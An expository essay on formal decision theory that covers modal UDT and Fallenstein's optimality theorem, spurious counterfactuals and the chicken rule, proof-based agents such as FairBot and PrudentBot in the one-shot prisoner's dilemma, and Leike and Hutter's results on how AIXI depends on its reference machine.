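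Modal UDT has a list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and a list of actions. It chooses as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome and go through the actions in order. For each action, check whether PA proves that if the agent takes it, this outcome occurs. Take the first action that passes, and stop.
2. If no action passes, do the same for the next-best outcome, and so on down the list.
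3. If no action passes for any outcome, take the first action on the list as a default.

The agent needs a *halting oracle* for these checks, meaning a device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof and stops when it finds one will run forever if no proof exists, so an ordinary computer might never determine that there is none.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the listed outcomes are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and one-boxing comes first on the list of actions. The agent first checks whether PA proves that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If it did, the agent would one-box and get $1,000,000, so PA would have proved something false. Assuming that PA proves only truths, no such proof exists. PA doesn't prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000 either, because the agent would then two-box and get $1,000. The agent moves on to $1,000,000.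 It follows from the source code that one-boxing leads to a full opaque box, so PA proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and the agent one-boxes.

Soares and Fallenstein run the same search on a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, and the agent cooperates. They point out that the agent never has to find its copies in the environment, because a proof about the outcome already covers every place where its algorithm runs, even if the code there looks different. This avoids one difficulty with their diagrams of algorithms, which required someone to recognize the copies first.

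*From halting oracles to modal logic* illustrates the translation into logic with a smaller case. A program gives the agent 10 if it takes a certain action and 5 otherwise. Let *A* mean that the agent takes this action and *U* that it gets 10, so *U* ↔ *A*. The agent takes the action exactly when PA proves that doing so leads to 10, so *A* ↔ □(*A* → *U*). Replacing *U* with *A* gives *A* ↔ □(*A* → *A*). PA proves *A* → *A*, so *A* is true and the agent gets 10.

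### Fallenstein's optimality theorem

PA is sometimes too weak to identify the best action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains a program that gives 5 for one action, while the other action gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. This problem is fair, and since PA is consistent, the second action is better. But if the better action comes first on modal UDT's list, the agent takes the other one and gets only 5.

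If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so the agent would accept the first implication it checked, take the risky action and get 0. PA can prove this. If PA also proved that the risky action leads to 10, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The agent therefore finds no proof for 10 and moves on to 5, which it can prove for the safe action. If we add the consistency of PA as an axiom, the agent can prove that the risky action leads to 10, and takes it.

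In November 2014 Benja Fallenstein showed that something similar works for every fair problem. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, gets the best outcome that any agent can get. The result grew out of Fallenstein's work with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares, in which the three had proved a version for agents that search only proofs of limited length.

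Let *f*(*i*) be the outcome for agents that take action *i*, and let the axiom φ state that, for every *i*, an agent that always takes action *i* gets *f*(*i*). Every agent takes one of the listed actions, so none can do better than the best of these outcomes. Call that outcome *j*\*, and let *i*\* be the first action on the list that leads to it.

*The good action passes the check.* PA with φ has to prove that if modal UDT takes action *i*\*, it gets outcome *j*\*. Because the problem is provably extensional, PA proves that if modal UDT takes *i*\*, it gets the same outcome as an agent that always takes *i*\*, and φ states that this outcome is *j*\*.

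*Nothing earlier in the search passes.* Suppose some earlier pair of outcome *j* and action *i* did pass, and consider the first such pair. The agent would take action *i* and, since φ is true and PA proves only truths, would get outcome *j*. If *j* is better than *j*\*, this contradicts the fact that *j*\* is the best outcome any agent can get. If *j* is the same as *j*\*, then *i* leads to the best outcome and comes before *i*\*, which contradicts the fact that *i*\* is the first such action. So the search reaches *i*\* and stops there.

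An agent that knows the payoff of every action can still reason itself into the wrong one, because it reasons about its own action while choosing it. The theorem rules this out for modal UDT, so the result is less trivial than it may seem.

### Rivals and consistency axioms

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that modal UDT also meets Christiano's weaker standard. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any decision theory in Fallenstein's framework, provided that modal UDT's proof system proves only truths and can prove which action the other theory takes and which outcome it gets.

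The argument resembles the first half of the earlier proof. Suppose the rival takes action 3 and gets the second-best outcome. By extensionality, the proof system can prove that modal UDT would also get that outcome from action 3, so the search stops at that pair or an earlier one. The implication it finds is true, so the agent gets at least the second-best outcome. The axiom needs to cover only what this rival does and gets, not the payoffs of other actions.

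A comment on the post reports a simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff that removes the need to know the payoffs in advance and write a special axiom for them. Let PA+1 be PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Any formula of GL without variables is either provable or refutable in PA+*n* if *n* is large enough, a result found in George Boolos's work on provability logic. Fallenstein's table of payoffs is such a formula. So for every provably extensional problem, modal UDT using PA+*n* gets the best available outcome for all large enough *n*.

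### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility result

Every decision theory in the framework fails some fair problem, and modal UDT with a given axiom is such a theory. The two theorems are compatible because they put "for every" and "there is" in a different order:

- For every decision theory, there is a fair problem on which it gets less than another theory would.
- For every fair problem, there is a true axiom with which modal UDT gets the best outcome.

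In the second theorem, we choose the axiom after seeing the problem. The second theorem would contradict the first only if one axiom worked for all fair problems.

One example is the evil problem for modal UDT with plain PA, two actions and two outcomes. The agent would take action 2 only if PA were consistent but proved its own inconsistency. PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, so the agent takes action 1, and the evil problem gives the best outcome for action 2. Neither PA nor PA+1 can prove that the agent takes action 1, but PA+2 can, so modal UDT with PA+2 takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. That version has its own evil problem, which some version with more axioms will solve.

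An agent that used all the consistency axioms at once would get the best outcome in every fair problem that Fallenstein's framework can express. But the agent itself would lie outside the framework, which allows a theory only finitely many extra axioms. Anyone who extended the framework to include the agent could build an evil problem for it in the same way.

### What the guarantee costs

The most obvious drawback is that the algorithm needs a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they intend the algorithm to define what it means to choose the best action, not to be run. The oracle is also less of an obstacle than it appears within Fallenstein's framework, because a computer can work out which formulas of GL are provable, although the general problem may take enormous amounts of time. Mihaly Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program that does this for agents defined in GL,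 and Fallenstein and Soares extended it to modal UDT. The bounded version of the theorem is more relevant to agents that have to reason in ordinary arithmetic with limited time.

Another drawback is that somebody has to choose the proof system. The theorem guarantees that some *n* is large enough for a given problem, but an agent whose *n* is too small gets no warning. In the example with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, the agent using PA finds a valid proof that the safe action yields 5, and nothing in its search indicates that it missed anything. Adding axioms is safe only if they are true, because the second half of the optimality argument relies on their truth. An agent with a false axiom might act on a false implication.

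The agent also needs the complete source code of its environment and a proof that some action leads to a definite outcome. Soares and Fallenstein note that this is a problem when outcomes depend on chance, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what the agent will do. The outcomes could be expected values instead, but then the agent has to prove the exact expected value of each action, which is rarely feasible in a complicated environment.

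### Spurious counterfactuals and the $5 bill

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains how a proof-searching agent can know all the payoffs and still choose badly. The agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. For each action, it tries possible payoffs in a fixed order until it finds one for which PA proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest payoff it found.

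The problem arises because any "if" statement with a false condition is true in classical logic. If the agent doesn't take the $10 bill, then "if the agent takes the $10 bill, it gets $0" is true, and so is "if the agent takes the $10 bill, it gets $1 million". Such a statement is a *spurious counterfactual* when the agent uses it as information about what would happen.

Such statements do harm because of *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. For any statement φ,

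if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Löb's theorem means that PA can prove "if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction. Patrick LaVictoire, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), explains that Löb's theorem appears so often in this research because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

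Suppose that, for the $10 bill, the agent tries a payoff of $0 first, and for the $5 bill it tries $5 first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5 bill.
2. Then PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10 bill, and therefore that if it takes the $10 bill, it gets $0.
3. Because the agent tries $0 first, it records the $10 bill as worth $0. It records the $5 bill as worth $5, so it takes the $5 bill.
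4. PA can follow steps 1 to 3. It therefore proves that if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5 bill, the agent takes it.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5 bill. Since PA proves only truths, the agent does.

The agent never believes anything false. The statement "if the agent takes the $10 bill, it gets $0" is true because the agent doesn't take the bill, but the agent leaves the bill only because it acted on that statement. PA also proves that the $10 bill is worth $10, but the agent stops searching before it finds that proof.

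The argument depends on the agent knowing its search order, since otherwise it couldn't tell which of several proofs it would find first. Benson-Tilsen works out exactly how this order affects the choice. With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action if that action's true payoff and the first payoff the agent tries for it are both higher than the first payoff it tries for the better action. Here the first two amounts are both $5, and the first payoff the agent tries for the $10 bill is $0. If it tried $10 first for that bill, it would take the $10 bill.

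### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's remedy was to make it impossible for the agent to prove that it won't take an action. Slepnev's 2011 agent first checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, and if so, takes that action at once. People call this the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe". Taking the action would make the proved statement false, so if PA proves only truths, no such proof exists. The agent therefore never derives a payoff from the false supposition that it takes some action, and the only payoffs it can prove are the real ones.

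Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule, but its search order has much the same effect. Suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action. PA would then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, because a false supposition implies anything. The agent would therefore stop searching while still considering the best outcome. It couldn't stop at this action, so it would have to take another that PA also proves leads to the best outcome. The agent would then really get that outcome, so spurious proofs can exist but do no harm.

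Benson-Tilsen proves that the kind of agent in the $5 and $10 example can be sure of taking the best action, whatever the payoffs are, only if it tries the highest possible payoff first for every action. This amounts to playing chicken. He finds it unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he doubts whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep the rule. An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can face a corresponding problem. If it assigns an action a probability of 0, the expected value conditional on that action is undefined. Taking any such action immediately might raise its probability only to something infinitesimal.

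On fair problems, the agent could avoid spurious counterfactuals much more simply. It could calculate what other programs get, such as one that always takes the $10 bill, and copy the most successful. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this, but he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction, which requires an agent to reason about its own output.

Readers of Slepnev's post suggested other remedies. One was to ignore an implication if PA can disprove its first part with a shorter proof than it needs for the implication. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a criterion by changing the formal system to make certain proofs longer. Another was to have the agent act randomly with a tiny probability, so that it could never rule out an action. This works in Newcomb's problem if the agent and the predictor's copy of it act randomly on the same occasions, but Slepnev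 considered that unrealistic for separate copies in a prisoner's dilemma. LessWrong's *spurious counterfactuals* page lists further proposals from 2021 and 2023.

The chicken rule also protects an agent only when it reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the same search to advise a different program, which can choose High, Med or Low for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but always chooses Low. PA can prove that the program doesn't choose Med, so it can also prove that if the program chooses Med, it gets 3. If the search considers Med before High, it recommends Med. To Soares and Fallenstein, this suggests that logical implication may be the wrong way to express what would have happened if an algorithm had returned something else.

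### Problems that depend on what is provable

Fallenstein's theorem doesn't cover environments that read the agent's source code and respond to what PA can prove about it. Such problems generally aren't extensional, and the first half of the optimality proof fails without extensionality.

LaVictoire and Herreshoff found two simple problems of this kind that no theory in the framework can win together. There are two actions, *a* and *b*, and the outcome is either good or bad. In the first problem, the outcome is good exactly if PA proves that the agent takes *a*. In the second, it is good exactly if PA proves that the agent takes *b*. Always taking *a* wins the first problem, and always taking *b* wins the second. A theory has the source code of whichever problem it faces, so it might seem able to choose *a* in one and *b* in the other. The proof that it can't win both has three steps:

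1. A theory in the framework can use only facts about what is provable. If PA were inconsistent, everything would be provable, so these facts would be the same in both problems and the theory would take the same action in both.
2. PA can prove step 1. It therefore proves that if the theory takes *a* in the first problem and *b* in the second, PA is consistent.
3. If the theory won both problems, PA would prove that it takes *a* in the first and *b* in the second. PA would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

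A stronger proof system doesn't help here. The agent might well take *a* in the first problem and *b* in the second, but PA couldn't prove both facts, and these environments reward only what PA can prove. We could always choose a better axiom after seeing a fair problem, but these two problems stay the same whatever axiom we choose. Every version of modal UDT fails at least one of them.

In another problem, the chicken rule leads modal UDT with plain PA to a worse choice. Action 2 always gives the second-best of three outcomes. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. An agent that simply takes action 1 gets the best outcome, but modal UDT with plain PA takes action 2. PA can show that modal UDT would take action 1 only if its built-in version of the chicken rule forced it to, after a proof that it doesn't take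 action 1. So PA proves that action 1 would lead to the worst outcome. The agent has a definite answer for each action, and both are consistent with what it does, but the answer for action 1 seems wrong as an account of what would happen if the agent took it. Modal UDT with PA+1 takes action 1 and gets the best outcome.

### Programs that read each other's code

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a problem of this kind when two programs can read each other's source code before they move. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies what proof-searching programs do in a single round of this game. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator).

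Economists had already found a program that cooperates with itself and can't be exploited. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so two CliqueBots written slightly differently will defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

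Barasz and colleagues replace simulation with proof. Their FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. They call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA proves only truths.

It is less clear what two FairBots do when they meet. If both cooperate because each can prove that the other does, the story is consistent, but so is one in which neither finds a proof and both defect. Slepnev had already shown that they cooperate. Let *A* mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* that the second cooperates with the first. From their source code, PA proves □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. It follows that PA proves

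□(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both programs cooperate, so they do. The same theorem led an agent to take a $5 bill, but here it gives both programs the better result. This depends on FairBot requiring a proof before it cooperates. By the same argument, a program that cooperated by default and defected only if it proved that its opponent defects would defect against itself.

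This cooperation is more robust than CliqueBot's because the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages or use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues point out that the proof systems can even contradict each other, as when one has an axiom that PA is consistent and the other has an axiom that it isn't.

FairBot has the fault of cooperating with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could safely get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think that people who may regard this as decent behaviour are imagining the opponent as a person. They compare it to someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The cold virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but it would do so whatever the person decided, and the person does not owe it new hosts in return.

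Their PrudentBot avoids this with two checks. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second check. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom in PA+1, that PA is consistent, to cooperate with itself. It defects against DefectBot only if PA doesn't prove the falsehood that DefectBot cooperates, and showing this requires assuming that PA is consistent.

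The table gives the payoff to the program on the left against each opponent along the top:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Among these programs, PrudentBot dominates every other, since it does at least as well against each opponent and better against at least one. Its check on a third program is essential. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this type bases its choice only on how the opponent acts toward it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Once PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, PA can also prove that FairBot cooperates in return, so the program cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

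PrudentBot is no longer dominant once we add other opponents, such as TrollBot, which cooperates exactly with those programs that PA proves will cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. More generally, for any program *X*, there is an opponent that cooperates with everything except *X*, so no program can do best against all opponents. Allowing only *modal agents*, programs like FairBot and PrudentBot whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour, doesn't solve this problem. If two modal agents ever behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

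Barasz and colleagues describe two further obstacles to defining an optimal modal agent. One is that considering only modal opponents can hide an agent's weakness. JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents can't tell it apart from FairBot. But an ordinary program can exploit it by recognizing FairBot's source code, cooperating with FairBot and defecting against everything else.

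The other is that a modal agent has limited predictive power. Barasz and colleagues define a series of FairBot variants. Proving that they cooperate requires stronger and stronger consistency axioms as the series goes on. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will, beyond some point in the series, fail to establish mutual cooperation with any of the variants. On fair problems, we could choose a stronger proof system once we knew the problem, but a program that has to meet all these opponents needs its proof system in advance.

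Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Games with several good joint outcomes also raise a bargaining problem that PrudentBot doesn't solve. Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents it is likely to meet, since TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. Turning this into a theorem would require specifying which opponents are likely and how much weight each one gets. They leave open whether modal agents have a natural, nontrivial standard of optimality that some agent can meet.

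## AIXI and the average over all computable environments

A general way to weight opponents, or any other environments, is to give more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. In 2000 Marcus Hutter used this weighting to define AIXI, an ideal agent with the highest average reward over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this average can favour almost any behaviour, depending on the programming language used for the descriptions.

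### Actions, percepts and the value of a policy

AIXI is a Cartesian agent, which thinks outside its environment. At each step *t* it takes an action *a*ₜ, and the environment returns a *percept* that consists of an observation *o*ₜ and a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. The cycle then repeats. A policy π gives an action for every history of actions and percepts, and an environment ν gives a probability for each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. The percept may depend on everything that has happened so far, so an environment can change over time or contain other agents. It only has to be computable. (The formal definition is slightly wider and admits any environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.)

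The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the value at the start is

*V*(π, ν) = (1 − γ) × E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …],

where E is the average over the histories that π and ν produce together. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, and a reward of 0 at the first step followed by 1 at every later step is worth 0.9.

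### Why equal weights don't work

We can't compare decision procedures impartially by giving every environment the same weight. The *no free lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search problems in the 1990s, show why. Roughly, every algorithm does equally well if we average over all possible problems with equal weights.

For example, suppose an agent predicts three bits one at a time and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. The eight possible sequences have equal weight. Whatever the agent has seen so far, half of the remaining sequences continue with 0 and half with 1, so any prediction is right half the time. Every agent therefore averages 1.5 correct predictions, whether it looks for patterns and follows them, looks for patterns and bets against them, or always predicts 0. One policy can beat another on average only if some sequences have more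 weight than others. With infinitely many environments, equal weights aren't possible, because they couldn't add up to 1.

### The universal prior and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior in 1964 that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. It requires a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* *K*(ν) of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on the chosen machine, which people call the *reference machine*. The environment's weight is then

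*w*(ν) = 2^(−*K*(ν)).

An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about one millionth. Every computable environment gets positive weight. Leike and Hutter use the term *universal prior* more broadly, for any prior that gives positive weight to every environment in the class.

The weighted sum of all these environments is the *universal mixture*, ξ. We can treat ξ as an environment, since it also gives a probability for each percept. As percepts arrive, the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule, so environments that gave a higher probability to what happened gain weight relative to the others.

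AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. A policy's value in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the component environments, so AIXI has the highest weighted average over all computable environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI has the highest expected reward under this prior, but not the highest reward in every environment.

No program can compute AIXI, so it serves as an ideal, as modal UDT does. An optimal policy exists if there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards stay between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI's definition to agents that pursue something other than a sum of rewards. For these agents, an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that two histories have nearly the same utility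 if they agree for long enough.

### A formula for intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same average to measure other agents. They took intelligence to mean an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined the intelligence of a policy as

Υ(π) = Σ *w*(ν) × *V*(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments. *V* measures how well the agent achieves its goals, the sum covers the wide range, and *w* determines how much each environment counts. The formula also fills in the blanks in Benson-Tilsen's standard. The agent has unlimited resources, the class of problems is every computable environment, and the criterion is a weighted average.

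Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some computable environments always give a reward of 1 and others always give 0, whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since a policy that minimizes reward would maximize it if we replaced each reward *r* with 1 − *r*.

They also show that a computable policy can score as close to AIXI as we like by storing AIXI's responses for enough steps. With γ = 0.99, rewards after step 1,000 contribute at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, to the value. A lookup table of AIXI's responses for the first 1,000 steps would therefore score within 0.00004 of AIXI, even if it repeated a single action afterwards. The table would be enormous, and compiling it would require already knowing AIXI's responses.

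### Hutter's positive results

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. AIXI also has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score by definition, because it maximizes the quantity that the score measures.

His result about prediction limits how much worse the mixture can predict than the true environment μ. The mixture always gives the observed percepts at least *w*(μ) times the probability that μ gives them, so its total extra loss over unlimited time is at most log₂(1/*w*(μ)) bits, which equals *K*(μ) under Solomonoff's weights. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy therefore converges to the true value as AIXI follows that policy. The result doesn't cover actions that AIXI never takes. For example, a gambler who always plays the same slot machine doesn't learn how often the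 others pay.

The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on prediction. If a 200-bit program lets one machine run everything written for another, switching from the second machine to the first raises the complexity of any environment by at most 200 bits. The bound on total prediction loss therefore rises by at most 200 bits, however long the agent predicts. Leike and Hutter prove that nothing similar holds for the rewards AIXI obtains.

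### Every policy is Pareto optimal

They begin with Pareto optimality and show that every policy has it. Let π be any policy, and suppose that a rival dominates it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The two policies must differ somewhere. There is a history that both could produce, after which they choose different actions while future rewards still count.
2. Define an environment μ that first returns exactly the percepts in this history. If the agent then takes π's next action, μ gives a reward of 1 at every later step. If the agent takes any other action, μ gives 0 at every later step.
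3. In μ, both policies get the same rewards until they diverge. After that, π gets 1 forever and the rival gets 0 forever. The rival therefore does worse than π in a computable environment, which contradicts the assumption.

The environment μ is computable even if π isn't, because a program for μ only has to store a finite list of percepts and one action. For example, let π be "always press the left button", and suppose AIXI would press the right button first. If the environment gives reward 1 forever after an initial left press and 0 forever after an initial right press, π earns more than AIXI, so AIXI doesn't dominate π.

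The environment μ is also fair. It shows that every policy, even a foolish one, succeeds in some environment where its rival fails, whereas Fallenstein's evil problem shows that every theory of a certain kind fails somewhere. So although Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is true, it doesn't distinguish AIXI from a policy of doing nothing. Removing the more exotic environments from the class wouldn't help much, because μ needs only finitely many internal states.

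### A prior that enforces any policy

Dominance can't separate AIXI from other policies, so the case for AIXI depends on the weights on the environments. In Demski's finite setting, every undominated rule was best under some weighting of the worlds. Leike and Hutter prove something similar for AIXI. For any computable policy π, they construct a universal prior, which they call a *dogmatic prior*, that makes AIXI follow π unless the expected future reward from π becomes very low.

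Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. As soon as the agent departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

It still gives positive weight to every computable environment, because ξ does. It is therefore a universal mixture, and some universal prior produces it.

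While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to every percept. Whatever happens, Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged, so ν always has a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a share of ε/(1 + ε). The agent compares two options:

- If it continues with π, it expects the value that π has under ξ, because ν and ξ agree about what happens to an agent that follows π.
- If it departs from π, it expects 0 from ν and at most 1 from ξ. The total is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

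AIXI therefore continues with π whenever π's expected value under ξ is above ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains about 99% confident that departing from π leads to hell, so it values a departure at no more than 0.0099. As long as it expects a value of 0.3 from π, it will not depart, even if the true environment gives a reward of 1 for any other action.

Experience never corrects the belief, because AIXI could find evidence against it only by departing from π, and the belief keeps it from doing so. Benson-Tilsen's agent with its fear of bees never corrects its belief for the same reason. But AIXI makes no mistake in its calculations. It takes full account of what it could learn from an experiment, and by its own probabilities the experiment isn't worth the risk. Its predictions are also accurate on the path it takes, which is all that Hutter's guarantee covers.

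Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic prior for π limits AIXI to an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. A dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI playing a poor slot machine forever, as long as the machine sometimes pays out. The prior doesn't have this effect on an agent that cares only about the next reward, because that agent ignores later rewards, and it does learn to predict the bits.

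They also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent that maximizes reward over only its first *m* steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. A modified reference machine reads *m* random bits at the start. At each step it flips the agent's action if the corresponding bit is 1, and passes the result to the original machine. The original machine receives a random action whatever the agent does, so the first *m* percepts don't depend on the agent's choices. Every policy is optimal under this prior, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

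### The score depends on the reference machine

The same freedom affects the Legg-Hutter score. Suppose the agent's first action in an environment is either α, which earns a reward of 1 forever, or β, which earns 0 forever. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 0.999 and add an ordinary universal mixture with its weights multiplied by 0.001, which produces another universal mixture. A policy that starts with α scores 0.999 from the first part and a little more from the second. A policy that starts with β scores only from the second part, and gets less than 0.001, so no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

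We could just as well have given the weight of 0.999 to the environment in which α and β change places:

| First action | Score if α leads to reward 1 forever | Score if β leads to reward 1 forever |
|---|---|---|
| α | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| β | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

Suppose that AIXI, using the ordinary mixture, starts with α. The same behaviour then makes it almost as intelligent as possible by the first measure and almost as unintelligent as possible by the second. More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that for any version of AIXI, some universal mixture gives it a score as close to 0 as we like while other policies score close to 1. Even if we keep the measure fixed, a suitable dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score as close as we like to the lowest possible. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is also a measure by which it scores almost as high as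 any policy can.

The change that reverses the scores has little effect on prediction. Multiplying all the ordinary weights by 0.001 adds at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, to the bound on total prediction loss. A predictor can recover from a misleading prior because it receives the next observation whatever it predicted, but an agent that chooses the wrong first action in this environment has no later chance to correct it.

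### A natural machine or a relative theory

One reply is that these priors are contrived, and that we should use a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define naturalness by how easily universal machines simulate each other. Each machine would switch at random to simulating others, with shorter simulation programs more likely, and the machines simulated most often in the long run would count as the most natural. Müller found that these long-run frequencies don't settle into a stable distribution.

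Another proposal is to allow only machines that can simulate, and be simulated by, some standard machine using short programs. Somebody still has to choose the standard machine. The condition excludes indifference priors for long lifetimes, because the modified machine needs *m* extra bits to run the original. It is much less effective against dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard one. The number of extra bits the standard machine needs to run the dogmatic one depends mainly on the complexity of the standard machine and of π, and a policy such as "always press the left button" is very simple.

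Recent work has narrowed the search for a preferred machine but hasn't settled it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that any class of machines with the properties we want for induction can't allow arbitrary weights on its members. Leike and Hutter's constructions depend on that freedom, since they mix an ordinary prior with a large extra weight on one environment. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", like the players who both say "heads" in Schelling's game. People could still write programs in whatever language they prefer and translate them. This is reasonable for prediction, where a different choice would add only a limited number of errors. For an agent, agreeing on a machine removes the ambiguity in the score but doesn't guarantee that the agreed prior leads to good actions.

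The alternative is to accept AIXI as a relative theory, optimal only with respect to a chosen machine. Leike and Hutter accept this, though they think AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Most theories of rational choice are relative in this sense. CDT and EDT, for example, also take the agent's probabilities as given. But Hutter intended AIXI to be a nearly parameter-free standard for general intelligence, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) recall in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and the choice of reference machine can determine almost everything the agent does.

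Over the class of all computable environments, the main optimality claims for AIXI now stand as follows:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| It has the highest average reward under its own prior | True for every reference machine, by definition |
| It is Pareto optimal | True, but equally true of every policy |
| It has the highest Legg-Hutter score | Guaranteed only if the score uses AIXI's own prior |
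| It learns to predict the results of its own policy | True for every reference machine |
| It eventually acts almost optimally in every environment | False |

The last claim concerns asymptotic optimality, and some agents with added exploration achieve a weaker form of it. The appeal to a natural machine might still succeed, but it needs a definition of "natural" that excludes dogmatic priors for a better reason than their bad results, because otherwise whoever chooses the machine has already decided which behaviour to call good.

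### Agents inside the world they predict

The guarantee about prediction also assumes that the true environment is in the class AIXI considers, so that AIXI gives it some positive weight. AIXI can't always meet this condition, called the *grain of truth*. AIXI is uncomputable, so an environment that contains another AIXI is generally uncomputable too, and AIXI gives it no weight. When two AIXI agents interact, neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

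Adding the missing opponent to the class doesn't solve the problem. If the first agent adds the second agent's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. The second agent then has to add this new policy, which may change its own best policy, and so on. The agents need a class that already contains the best policies of agents that use that class.

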